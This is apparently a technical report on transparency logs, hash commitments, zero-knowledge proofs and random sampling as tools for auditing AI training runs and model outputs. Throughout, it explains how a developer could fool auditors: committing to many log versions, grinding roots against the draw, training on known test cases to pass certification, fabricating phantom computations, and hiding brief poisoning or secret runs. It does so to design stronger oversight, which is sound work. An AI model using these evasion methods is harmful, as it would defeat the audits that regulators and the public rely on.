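The oldest large example is Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's website presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. If an authority issues a false certificate, an attacker can impersonate the bank. Engineers created Certificate Transparency after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority, in 2011. It works as follows:

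1. The authority sends each certificate to one or more public logs, often just before issuing it.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to including the certificate.
3. The website presents the timestamp along with the certificate. Browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without one, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything.
4. The bank regularly checks the logs for certificates in its name that it never ordered.

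If the bank finds a false certificate, it can ask the authority to revoke it, or complain to the companies that decide which authorities browsers trust. If the log never adds a certificate it has timestamped, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. The logs allow the people affected to find false certificates but, as Laurie and colleagues point out, don't prevent them.

This works because outsiders can read the entries. The bank knows which certificates it ordered and can look for others without anyone's permission. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes three checks on the log's operator: that entries are included, that the log only grows, and that all readers see the same entries. It distinguishes these from a fourth check, on whether the entries are true, and says, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The fourth check is the reason for having a log, and only someone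 who understands the entries can do it.

Who can do the fourth check depends on the log. The Go programming language has a public log that lists a hash for every version of every package, and anyone can download the whole list and check that no version has two different hashes. The log for USB Armory, a small secure computer, ties each firmware release to its source code, so anyone can rebuild the release and compare the hashes.

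Outsiders can use a log of training hashes to confirm the order in which the developer submitted them, the date by which each one existed, and that none has disappeared since. They can't distinguish the hash of a true record from the hash of a forged one, or from 32 random bytes. Only an auditor who opens the record can begin to check whether it is true.

Inclusion and consistency proofs can expose an entry that someone has removed from the log, but not a record that the developer never submitted. Kamimura claims more, arguing that the two proofs together let an auditor detect selectively omitted records. The draft also proposes numbering the records so that gaps are visible, but this doesn't help if the developer assigns the numbers and numbers only the records it wants to include.

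Each entry also needs enough information for the auditor to find it. If developers submitted bare hashes to a shared log, one of them could log both an honest and a doctored version of a run, and the auditor couldn't tell that the two entries belonged together. If each entry instead contained the developer's signature, a run number, the range of steps and the root, an auditor who found two roots for the same steps could ask why. To be sure of finding both, the auditor would have to download the entire log because, according to transparency.dev, a log can't prove that a search returned every match.

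Valsorda considers the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log, since an entry with too much information exposes private data. His directory hides email addresses with a keyed hash that only the operator can compute, because anyone could test guesses against an ordinary hash. It also lists only a hash of each user's key, so nobody can plant offensive text in a log whose entries can't be deleted. The software saves the original key before it logs the hash. If the operator lost the original, nobody could tell the accident from a refusal to reveal a malicious key. A developer that lost a record after logging its hash would have the same problem.

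### Logs for AI models

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, created after the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, adapted it to AI models. A developer publishing a model would

1. log in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft
2. create a temporary signing key and get a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to its identity
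3. hash the model's files and sign the hash
4. send the hash, certificate and signature to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and receive an inclusion proof
5. publish the proof with the model.

The developer no longer needs the key after this, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Anyone who downloads the model can check that it matches the logged version. As with certificate logs, someone can recognise false entries, because the developer can watch Rekor for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

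Hashing takes most of the time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing the files of Llama-3.1-405B, about 2.3 terabytes, took 1,941 seconds (32 minutes), while signing and logging added about 0.6 seconds. Hashing a single one-terabyte file took 800 seconds, and saving it took 4,151 seconds. Disk speed was the main limit. At the Llama rate, hashing the 1,863 GiB Olmo checkpoint would take about 28 minutes, which is manageable for an occasional checkpoint but not for every step.

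A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the developer trained it, so Meiklejohn and colleagues propose also committing to the training data. The developer places each item in a Merkle tree, using a secret key to calculate the item's position from its contents. It can later prove that an item is in the tree, or that the item's position is empty, without revealing any other item. Committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. Such proofs could help answer an author who asks whether a book was in the data, provided the developer used exactly the same text. But the developer chooses what goes into the tree, and Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the tree might not match the data used in training. They suggest adding a proof of training or protected hardware, but they built neither.

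Logs also change over time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that is cheaper to run, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* documents a software project that uses it, but Sigstore has since decided to keep the first version as the default on its public service. Switching would break existing software, as would the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures. Operators also shut logs down, as Valsorda did with a certificate log in January 2026, leaving only a downloadable archive. A developer that relies on a public log for years would need to keep its own copies of the signed roots, cosignatures and proofs.

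### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

At least one AI company already publishes hashes and opens them later, though for software bugs rather than training. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws, which it reports privately to the software's maintainers so they have time to fix them before attackers learn about them. Meanwhile, Anthropic (2026) lists a hash of each finding in a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026.

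Each hash is a 64-byte SHA-3-512 digest of a structured text document. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the field order and spacing so that everyone who hashes the document gets the same result. The fields include the project, the type of bug, its location in the code, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a SHA-256 hash of the demonstration attack. Anthropic lists no salt among them, which matters little because nobody is likely to guess a long technical description word for word.

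Anthropic opens each entry in stages:

- Before it has notified the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a commitment date.
- After it has sent the report, the ledger adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
- When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic reveals the project and type of bug and publishes the original document. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the entry.

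Outsiders get something to read at the last stage. The maintainers can also tell whether a reported bug is real, as a bank can recognise a false certificate. Training logs have no disclosure window, so a hash could stay unopened indefinitely unless an auditor challenged it.

Anthropic will never reveal some of its entries. It withdraws an entry if the finding turns out to be wrong or already known, or if someone edits the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. An entry withdrawn before it was revealed shows only its hash and commitment date, crossed out. Anthropic also marks duplicates of its own findings, and by November it had found so many that three of its published totals were lower than in October, though the hashes stayed on the list. This is reasonable for bug reports, since some will be mistaken. In a training log, the same rule would let a developer commit to several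 versions of a record and withdraw all but the most convenient, so an auditor would need the right to open withdrawn entries too.

The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. According to Anthropic, "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it. A reader who first sees an entry in November with a September date has to trust Anthropic that the date is right. This matters little for bug reports, but in a sampling scheme such dates would be useless as evidence that the developer committed before the sample was drawn.

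Anthropic says it never removes hashes. With each update it publishes a SHA-3-512 checksum of the data behind the page, which lets readers confirm that the page matches the downloadable data. The version of 2 November was revision 40. Since Anthropic publishes the page, the data and the checksum, it could change all three together, and only someone who had saved an earlier revision would notice. Anthropic describes no outside party that cosigns the ledger.

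Adding one would take little work. Anthropic could put the hashes in a Merkle tree and, at each update, send the new root and a consistency proof to several independent witnesses. For a list of 7,349 entries, the proof would contain at most 14 hashes. The witnesses could then confirm that no hash had disappeared and that all readers saw the same list, as long as readers checked the cosignatures. Withdrawals and other status changes would have to be new entries, because Anthropic could no longer change old ones.

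The cosignatures would also date the hashes independently. If Anthropic added an entry in November but gave it a September commitment date, the first root to include it would carry a November cosignature.

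## What does a hash prove about data that nobody opens?

Auditors will never open most of the hashes that developers publish. In the earlier example of ten thousand openings among a million records, 99 per cent stay sealed. Even if independent witnesses have cosigned the log, so that nobody disputes the dates, an outsider can conclude very little about the sealed records.

An unopened commitment supports only the claim that, if someone later produces a matching record and salt, the record existed in exactly that form by the commitment's date. Writing a record afterward to match the published hash would take an infeasible number of attempts.

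The hash proves something narrow but useful. If an investigator asks in 2028 about a training run from 2026, the developer can't hand over a clean data log written for the occasion, because the log has to match a hash published in 2026, before the developer knew what the investigator would ask.

A published hash proves almost nothing until someone produces a matching record. The publisher may never have had one, since a developer could copy a hash from a competitor's log entry and sign it as its own.

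### What doesn't follow from the hash

Suppose a developer logs a single root on 1 March with the label "run 17, steps 1 to 100,000", and nobody ever challenges it.

The developer may have logged 32 random bytes instead of a hash. SHA-256 output also looks random, so no test of the bytes would reveal this. Or the developer may have hashed real checkpoints in March and wiped the disks in April to make room for the next run, and the root would look the same.

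The records may exist but be false. The entry for step 5,000 could list a batch of encyclopedia articles when the chips were training on exploit code.

The records may also all be accurate but come from a different run. The developer could label the transcript of an old, harmless model as run 17, and an auditor who replayed any segment would get matching weights. To discover the switch, the auditor would have to compare the last committed checkpoint with the model the developer released as the product of run 17.

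The developer may have left steps out of the log, such as 200 steps in the middle. It can make such gaps detectable by publishing a commitment to each checkpoint, in order, together with the number of checkpoints. Each checkpoint then ends one segment and begins the next. Suppose the true sequence was W0, W1, W2, W3 and the developer wants to hide the training between W1 and W2. It has to claim that the batches it used after W2 led from W1 to W3, but replaying those batches from W1 would not produce W3. The auditor also needs to check both ends of the sequence, by generating W0 from a seed and comparing the final checkpoint with the released model. Only an auditor who replays the affected segment will notice the gap, because the published log is an unbroken list of 32-byte values either way.

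Finally, a complete record of run 17 provides no evidence about run 18. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. A developer could log a run of 9 × 10^24 operations, train the same model past the threshold in an unlogged run, and truthfully open every record of the first. Evidence of the second run would have to come from outside the log, for example from a count of chip hours.

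### Committing to several versions

A commitment binds the developer to one record, but the developer can publish as many commitments as it likes. As in the timestamping example, it could commit to an honest data log and a doctored one on the same day. This would prepare it for one uncertainty, such as whether regulators will object to text from medical forums, because it could later open whichever log suited it.

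A developer would need 2^20, or about a million, versions to cover every combination of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. Their hashes fill only 34 megabytes, and a Merkle tree can hold all the versions under a single root, so the developer need only publish that root. Limiting each run to one root therefore isn't enough. The auditor also needs a rule that fixes the number of leaves and the position of each record, such as leaf 5,000 for step 5,000, so that a version in any other position doesn't count.

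Committing to extra versions of a log also weakens random checks. Suppose a developer skipped some of the promised training and fabricated the missing segments, and a random draw has a 90 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. If the developer commits to twenty logs with the fabricated segments in different places, and the chances are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that the draw misses every fabricated segment in at least one log. The developer can then present that log as the real one.

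If the draw depends on the root itself, the developer can privately try different roots until the draw misses every fabrication, then publish only that root. Changing one salt changes the root and therefore the draw, and calculating the new root for a million records takes only about 20 hashes. In this example, the developer would need about ten attempts on average. Basing the draw on randomness that doesn't exist until after publication, like the future block hash in *SciCheck*, prevents this as long as the auditor accepts only one root per run.

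The auditor can enforce that limit by giving each run a number before it starts and accepting only one signing key for that run. Otherwise, the developer could submit the alternatives through a subsidiary.

### Guessing what a hash covers

Without a salt, an outsider can recover a guessable record by hashing guesses until one matches, as with the benchmark score that had only 1,001 possible values. Longer records can be just as vulnerable. A settings file may be several kilobytes long, but a competitor that uses the same software can fill in most of it and guess the rest. With 100 possible learning rates, 50 batch sizes, 200 layer widths and 100 depths, there are 100 million possible files, which a modern GPU can hash in seconds.

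A Merkle tree can also expose records that nobody has challenged. When a developer opens record 3 in the eight-record tree shown earlier, it also has to hand over c4, the commitment to record 4. If record 4 has no salt, the auditor can test guesses about its contents against c4. Using the same salt for the whole log doesn't help, because the first opening reveals it. Each record needs its own random salt, which the developer has to keep for as long as the record.

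### Why the test has to come after the commitment

An auditor can reach a false conclusion even when a commitment is binding and every later proof about it is correct. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this for schemes that certify a private model, in which the developer commits to a model and then uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the auditor, without revealing the model, that it passes a test. The problem arises when the developer knows the test questions before it commits.

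Their running example is an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. The company saves money when the model denies them, and the auditor wants proof that the model is at least 95 per cent accurate on a set of test claims. If the company has the test claims in advance, it can do the following:

1. It puts the test claims into its training data, with the correct decisions.
2. For each test claim and each numerical feature, such as the amount claimed, it adds two near copies, one with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value. It labels both "deny".
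3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, until every final group contains only one kind of decision.

Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if it is almost identical to one of the test claims. It gets the whole test right and denies nearly all other claims. The company can commit to its data and model, then truthfully prove that it trained the model correctly on that data and that the model passes. But the company cheated when it chose the data, and the proofs don't cover that choice.

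The team tested a variant of the attack in which the model learned to give wrong answers outside the test set. They used six public datasets, including records on income, credit and criminal reoffending, with test sets of 1,000 cases each, or 500 for the smallest dataset. One such model scored more than 99 per cent on the auditor's test but less than 30 per cent on new cases from the same source. Random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, since there were only two possible answers.

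A similar attack worked on fairness audits. The auditor measured the gap between how often the model gave men and women a favourable decision. The gap could range from 0 (equal rates) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). On three datasets, it was close to 0 in the audit and close to 1 on new cases. Some of the attacks worked even when the developer had seen only a small fraction of the test data.

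An auditor may not be able to detect a forgery by checking whether the training data looks odd. Luck and colleagues prove that a developer can always pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of averages, by adding enough extra copies of the test cases to its training data. In their experiments, a test that compares the spread of values also usually missed the forgery. The researchers think other statistical tests are unlikely to do much better, but haven't ruled it out.

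Most of these results come from decision trees and tabular data. The results for neural networks are preliminary, and the team didn't test the attack on large language models. But a language model developer could use a cruder method and train on the questions in a public benchmark.

Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six were vulnerable only under certain conditions, because they suggested using public datasets without saying when the developer would see the test data. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it guarantees only a result on one particular test set, and an auditor wants to know how the model will behave in use.

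The solution is to change the order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test cases at random and sends them.
3. The developer proves that the committed model passes on those cases.

The developer can no longer fit the model to the test, so the result is also evidence of how the model handles new cases. For an error limit of 5 per cent and 10,000 test cases, the auditor would accept up to 7 per cent errors in the sample. A model with a true error rate above 9 per cent would then pass less than once in a thousand audits. With 40,000 cases, the 7 per cent threshold falls to 6 per cent and the 9 per cent error rate to 7 per cent.

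An auditor can safely reuse test cases only if the developer hasn't seen them, and writing new ones is expensive. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in August 2026 in which AVERI, an auditing institute, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google wasn't allowed to see. Evaluators usually send their prompts through the developer's service, where the developer can read them. The trial instead relied on protected hardware and selective redaction of code, but Google still had a role in the chain of trust.

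Even with the right order, the developer still chooses the training data, which can cause problems. Luck and colleagues show this with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to obscure each person's influence on the model. The amount of noise depends on how much one record can change the model. If the developer includes the same person's record ten times, that person has more influence than the noise can hide, yet the developer can still prove that it added the prescribed noise. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, so that the developer could prove that no one appears twice, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

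Order also matters for questions about training data. If an auditor announces which forbidden documents it will look for before the developer publishes its commitment, the developer has time to paraphrase them or leave them out of the log.

### What a few openings can establish about the rest

If an auditor opens 500 records and all of them are true, that is evidence about the records it left closed, much as a poll of 500 voters is evidence about a whole country. The strength of the evidence depends on how many records the auditor opens and how it runs the check.

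The auditor has to choose the records at random. If it always opens the first and last hundred steps of a run, the developer only needs to be honest about those steps. An auditor may also have good reason to open a suspicious record, but a clean result there is evidence only about that record.

The draw can select only records on the list, so the developer has to commit to the full list, including its length, before the draw.

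Failing to open a record has to carry a penalty. Suppose the auditor names 100 segments. The developer opens 97, which are all in order, and blames a disk failure for the other three. If that excuse carries no penalty, a dishonest developer will claim a disk failure whenever the auditor draws a false segment. The 97 good segments are then very weak evidence, and the auditor should count the other three as failures. The penalty also gives a covert adversary a reason to keep honest records.

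Finally, the auditor needs a test, such as replay, that can detect a false record, because a matching hash doesn't show that the record is true.

Under these conditions, a clean sample is evidence that few of the records are false, but it can't rule out a single false record among a million.

Sampling works the same way for individual calculations. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the operator of a cloud model commit to the intermediate values of a calculation in a Merkle tree. The operator then opens only the values along randomly chosen paths, instead of proving the whole calculation. On Llama-2-7B and a small image model, this cut the time to produce the evidence from minutes to milliseconds. The method is faster because it checks less, so an operator who alters a small part of the calculation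 may go undetected.

Cankaya would likewise draw random samples from records that the developer committed to beforehand, to keep the cost of checking low.

### Proofs about records that stay sealed

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show, for example, that a sealed record contains no copy of a certain photograph. The developer needs the record itself to produce the proof, so a successful proof also shows that the record is not random bytes and that it still existed when the developer made the proof.

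Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built such a system, called ZkAudit. It has two parts. In the first, the developer

1. publishes a commitment to every item in the training data
2. takes the order of the items from a public source of randomness, so that it can't choose an order that suits it
3. proves, one batch at a time, that each update to the weights followed from the data and the previous weights
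4. publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second part, an auditor sends a question written as a program that takes the data and weights as input. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof that it ran the program on the committed data and weights.

The proofs are quick to check but slow to make. For one training step on a single image, with a small image-recognition model, making a proof took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The team estimated that proving that none of the 1,020 training images in a set of flower photographs resembled a copyright holder's work would cost $108 in cloud computing, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, proving the same for the 3.7 billion sequences in the 30-trillion-token dataset would cost about $370 million, and a language model would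 need far more computation per item.

ZkAudit prevents a developer from committing to harmless data and then presenting a model trained on something else, because the developer has to prove that the committed data produced the committed weights. It doesn't prevent the developer from poisoning its own data, as in the insurance example, and it reveals the model's architecture. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest making the commitments by publishing hashes of the data and weights. If the hashes are unsalted, anyone with a copy of an image could check whether it was in the dataset.

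ZkAudit would be too slow for the largest models. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, an earlier estimate for proofs of training put the extra work at about 500,000 times the training itself. They propose proving only randomly chosen pieces of a run, and tying those pieces to evidence that the developer doesn't control:

1. Before training, the developer publishes h = H(H(specification) ‖ root of dataset ‖ root of starting weights). The specification describes the model and one complete training step, and stays private.
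2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer and add the hashes to a chain.
3. An auditor's device hashes the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals the random seed that selects the pieces to check.
5. The developer reruns the selected calculations. It then proves in zero knowledge that the values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct.

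The network device is needed because the developer produces all the other commitments. Without it, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn, a developer could fabricate a consistent set of commitments for "phantom computations" that never took place. ZkAudit has a related limit, since a valid proof shows that the committed data leads to the committed weights, but not which model the developer released.

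The design would also let a developer prove facts during a run, such as that its total computation was still below a legal threshold.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a $100 million training run, excluding the cost of making the proofs. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. They expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems.

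The design covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. It also can't monitor traffic between GPUs in the same server. When a model is divided among those GPUs in one common way, the existing settings that make results repeatable cut bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

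### FlashProve

Proofs have advanced further for finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. The provider commits to the model's weights once and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

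Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the costs:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is good for roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes around nine seconds.
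- Each of those proofs is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor with 24 threads.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

This is a large improvement over VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

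The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain. It works only for mixture-of-experts models and doesn't hide their architecture. Infobae also reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the weights.

FlashProve also requires integer arithmetic and a fixed rule for choosing each token, whereas commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point version of the model matched the integer version's preferred token at every position. An honest provider would therefore have to serve the integer version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance.

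Anthropic used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is secure. Those proofs don't cover the fast checking program that most people would use, although that program agreed with the slower, formally verified one on every test proof. Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

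After checking a run against its sealed training log, an auditor could ask the provider to use FlashProve to prove that its replies to users came from the resulting weights. FlashProve's commitment covers a compressed 4-bit copy of the weights, while the log covers the original checkpoint, so the auditor would also need evidence that the copy came from that checkpoint.

FlashProve can't prove anything about training. The weights change at every training step, so the developer would need another 39 minutes to commit to them each time. Even without that delay, a single H100 proving 110 tokens a second would take about 8,600 years to prove one pass over 30 trillion tokens. The 16,384 chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would need more than six months to prove only the calculation of the model's outputs, without the updates to its weights.

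Researchers differ on how much to rely on these proofs. Cankaya would rather rerun calculations on isolated machines and keep the proofs as a backup, to use if they mature. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of a research meeting, is more optimistic about proofs for finished models and describes real-time proofs for the most advanced ones as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Which claims need more than a hash

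The table assumes that the commitment has a trustworthy date and that nobody has opened it.

| Claim | Does the hash alone support it? | What else the auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| If a matching record appears, it existed in that form by the commitment date | Yes | Nothing |
| The hash covers a real record, not random bytes | No | An opening, or a zero-knowledge proof about the record |
| The developer still has the record | No | A recent opening, or a recent proof that needs the whole record |
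| The record is true | No | A replay, or matching evidence from a device that the developer doesn't control |
| The record describes the run behind a particular model | No | A match between the last checkpoint and the released weights |
| The record of the run is complete | No | A fixed number of checkpoints, a known start and end, and replays of randomly chosen segments |
| The developer committed to only one version | No | One numbered entry per run, fixed positions for records, and a search of the whole log |
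| The training data contained no copy of a certain work | No | A search of all the committed data, or a proof about it, plus evidence that the model was trained on that data alone |
| The model will do well on new cases | No | A test on fresh cases drawn after the commitment |
| No other training run took place | No | Monitoring of chips and data centres outside the log |

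## How many records must be opened to catch a false one?

The number of records that must be opened depends on the share that is false, and hardly at all on the total. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of a training run, opening 300 records at random will probably reveal it, and is about as likely to do so with ten million records as with ten thousand. The same 300 openings will probably miss a single falsified segment.

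Suppose a share f of the records is false, counting any that the developer can't produce. A randomly drawn record is true with probability 1 − f, so k draws all land on true records with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Solving for k gives the number of openings needed for a chosen P:

k = log(1 − P) / log(1 − f)

For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false segment, the auditor must open k segments, where k is roughly 3 divided by f, the fraction of segments that are false. *SciCheck* sets its sample size this way. If a researcher fabricated 10 per cent of a run, opening 29 segments catches it 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the chances for a run of 10,000 segments, which are slightly higher than the formula's because the auditor never draws the same segment twice.

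| False segments | 29 openings | 230 openings | 300 openings | 3,000 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 25% | 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 3% | 21% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.3% | 2% | 3% | 30% |

If 1 per cent of the segments were false, an audit that opened 300 of them would find at least one false segment 95 per cent of the time. A clean result therefore doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the run is honest.

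Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers about 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. If 100 of the GPUs made zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen requests, they could check about 11,000 a day. If every request passed, the checks would show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules. That is a low limit for checking only one request in 1.6 million, but it would still allow almost five million violations a day.

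The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false record it opens. If the check misses half of them, the auditor must open about 600 records instead of 300 for the same 95 per cent chance of catching one.

The auditor should fix the number of openings rather than give each record a separate chance of selection. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) compares the two methods for 100 records, half of them bad. Opening exactly one record finds a bad one 50 per cent of the time. Giving each record a 1 per cent chance finds one only 39.5 per cent of the time, mostly because 37 per cent of draws select nothing.

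### Widespread and concentrated violations

Opening records at random works well when a violation affects much of the run. A developer that skips a tenth of the promised training, or mixes forbidden data into every batch, leaves false records throughout the log.

Other violations take up very little of the log. In the earlier example, a developer trains on code for cyberattacks for one afternoon. Four hours is 0.3 per cent of a 54-day run, or 31 segments out of 10,000, and 300 openings would have a 61 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the developer fits the forbidden material into a single segment, the chance falls to 3 per cent.

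A developer may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in its own model by adding only a few chosen texts to the training data. Liu and Sharma cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of poisoning takes a near-constant number of samples. If so, the false share of the log shrinks as training runs grow, and a fixed number of openings becomes less likely to catch a false record.

Dividing the run differently doesn't reduce how much training the auditor must replay. With 1,000 longer segments instead of 10,000, 300 openings would catch a single false segment 30 per cent of the time, but each replay would take ten times as long. When the violation fits inside one segment, the chance of catching it equals the fraction of the run that the auditor replays, so a 95 per cent chance would require repeating 95 per cent of the training.

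Searching text takes much less compute than replaying training, so an auditor looking for a forbidden document can search all the declared data instead of a sample. This finds the document if the developer declared it. If the developer logged a harmless document in its place, the auditor still has to replay the segment where the switch happened to discover it.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit applied the same calculation to chips in 2023. In his proposal, an inspector reads the snapshot hashes that the firmware has saved on randomly chosen chips. To find at least one snapshot from a forbidden run with probability p, the auditor has to inspect s chips in each inspection period:

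s ≥ [ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−r × Tm))) ] × (Tm / T)

The symbols are

- H, the size of the run the auditor wants to catch, in arithmetic operations
- a, the number of operations one chip performs in a day
- T, the length of the run in days
- C, the number of chips the developer owns
- r, the average number of snapshots each chip saves per day (Shavit writes f)
- Tm, the length of an inspection period in days.

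The run needs at least H / (a × T) chips. Dividing this number by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−r × Tm) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. The product of these two probabilities corresponds to the false share f in the simpler formula. The last factor divides the inspections among the periods of the run.

A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't show that the developer exceeded the threshold, because training could have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers runs of at least 2H operations, twice the threshold.

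One row of Shavit's table concerns Chinchilla-280B, a projected model that would take 9.9 × 10^24 operations to train. He assumes

- Nvidia H100 chips working without pause at 10^15 operations a second
- one snapshot per chip every ten days
- a 90 per cent chance of detection.

The numbers in the row fit a run lasting a year, which would occupy 314 chips, and inspections every 30 days.

| Chips the developer owns | Inspections per year |
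|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

The auditor must inspect a little under 1 per cent of the chips in each case. The number of inspections grows with the fleet because the same run occupies a smaller share of a larger fleet.

These are 2023 figures. A more current case is Cankaya's fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If those were H100s and a developer secretly used some of them for 90 days to train a model with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, the run would need at least 1,286 chips, or 0.64 per cent of the fleet. Under Shavit's other assumptions, the auditor would need about 376 inspections over the 90 days, or 126 every 30 days. If the chips were three times as fast, the run would need a third as many, and the auditor would need three times as many inspections.

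A run of 10^27 operations would be far easier to catch because it would occupy at least 64 per cent of the 200,000 chips for 90 days. One inspection every 30 days would be enough. The number of inspections needed depends on the fleet's total capacity relative to the size of the run, so a fixed legal threshold becomes harder to enforce as developers buy more and faster chips. The largest runs should remain easy to detect as long as they use a large part of a developer's fleet.

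Shavit also considered whether a developer could lower its chance of being caught by changing the number of chips and the length of the run. Training on fewer chips for longer makes each inspection less likely to find one of them, but the auditor carries out more inspections before the run ends. These effects nearly cancel out, and even if the run takes 100 times as long, the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

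Companies have a better chance of evading detection if they collude. If ten companies each lend a few chips to a shared run, an auditor who inspects only one of them will probably find nothing. Shavit therefore proposes treating all the world's chips as one fleet. He estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear activity, had in 2021.

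### Where the random draw comes from

All these numbers hold only if the developer can't predict or influence the draw. Otherwise it could do honest work only on the segments that will be drawn, so it has to commit before anyone can know the draw.

The simplest source of randomness is the auditor, which can choose records in private and announce them after the developer has committed. The auditor can also keep its reasons secret. Shavit suggests that auditors could build up collections of undisclosed tests, much as the IAEA doesn't reveal all its methods. But outsiders can't tell whether the choice was random. A corrupt auditor could warn the developer in advance, and a hostile one could pick the records with the most valuable trade secrets and claim the choice was random. If the auditor publishes a hash of its random seed before the developer commits, it can't change the draw later, but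 it could still leak the seed to the developer.

A public source of randomness removes the need to trust the auditor's draw. Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol called NoCherry for private datasets such as AI test questions, and it would suit training records too. It relies on drand, a network whose members jointly publish a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the next value unless enough members collude. The protocol works as follows:

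1. The developer signs a list of salted hashes of its records, together with the number of the current drand round.
2. It sends the list to several independently run servers. Each server accepts it only if the value two rounds later is still more than a second away, and returns a signed receipt.
3. When drand publishes that value, a fixed calculation combines it with the hash of the list to select the records.
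4. The developer opens those records, and anyone with the receipts can repeat the calculation to confirm the selection.

The developer can't backdate its list as long as one of the required servers is honest. Karamuk and colleagues built and tested the system. For 100,000 records, committing took 200 milliseconds and checking a receipt took at most 239. In 630 trials with three servers, the servers that accepted a list always agreed on the round. But the short deadline caused some failures. In one set of 70 trials without deliberate delays, only 39 lists reached all three servers in time. Using a later round would leave more time.

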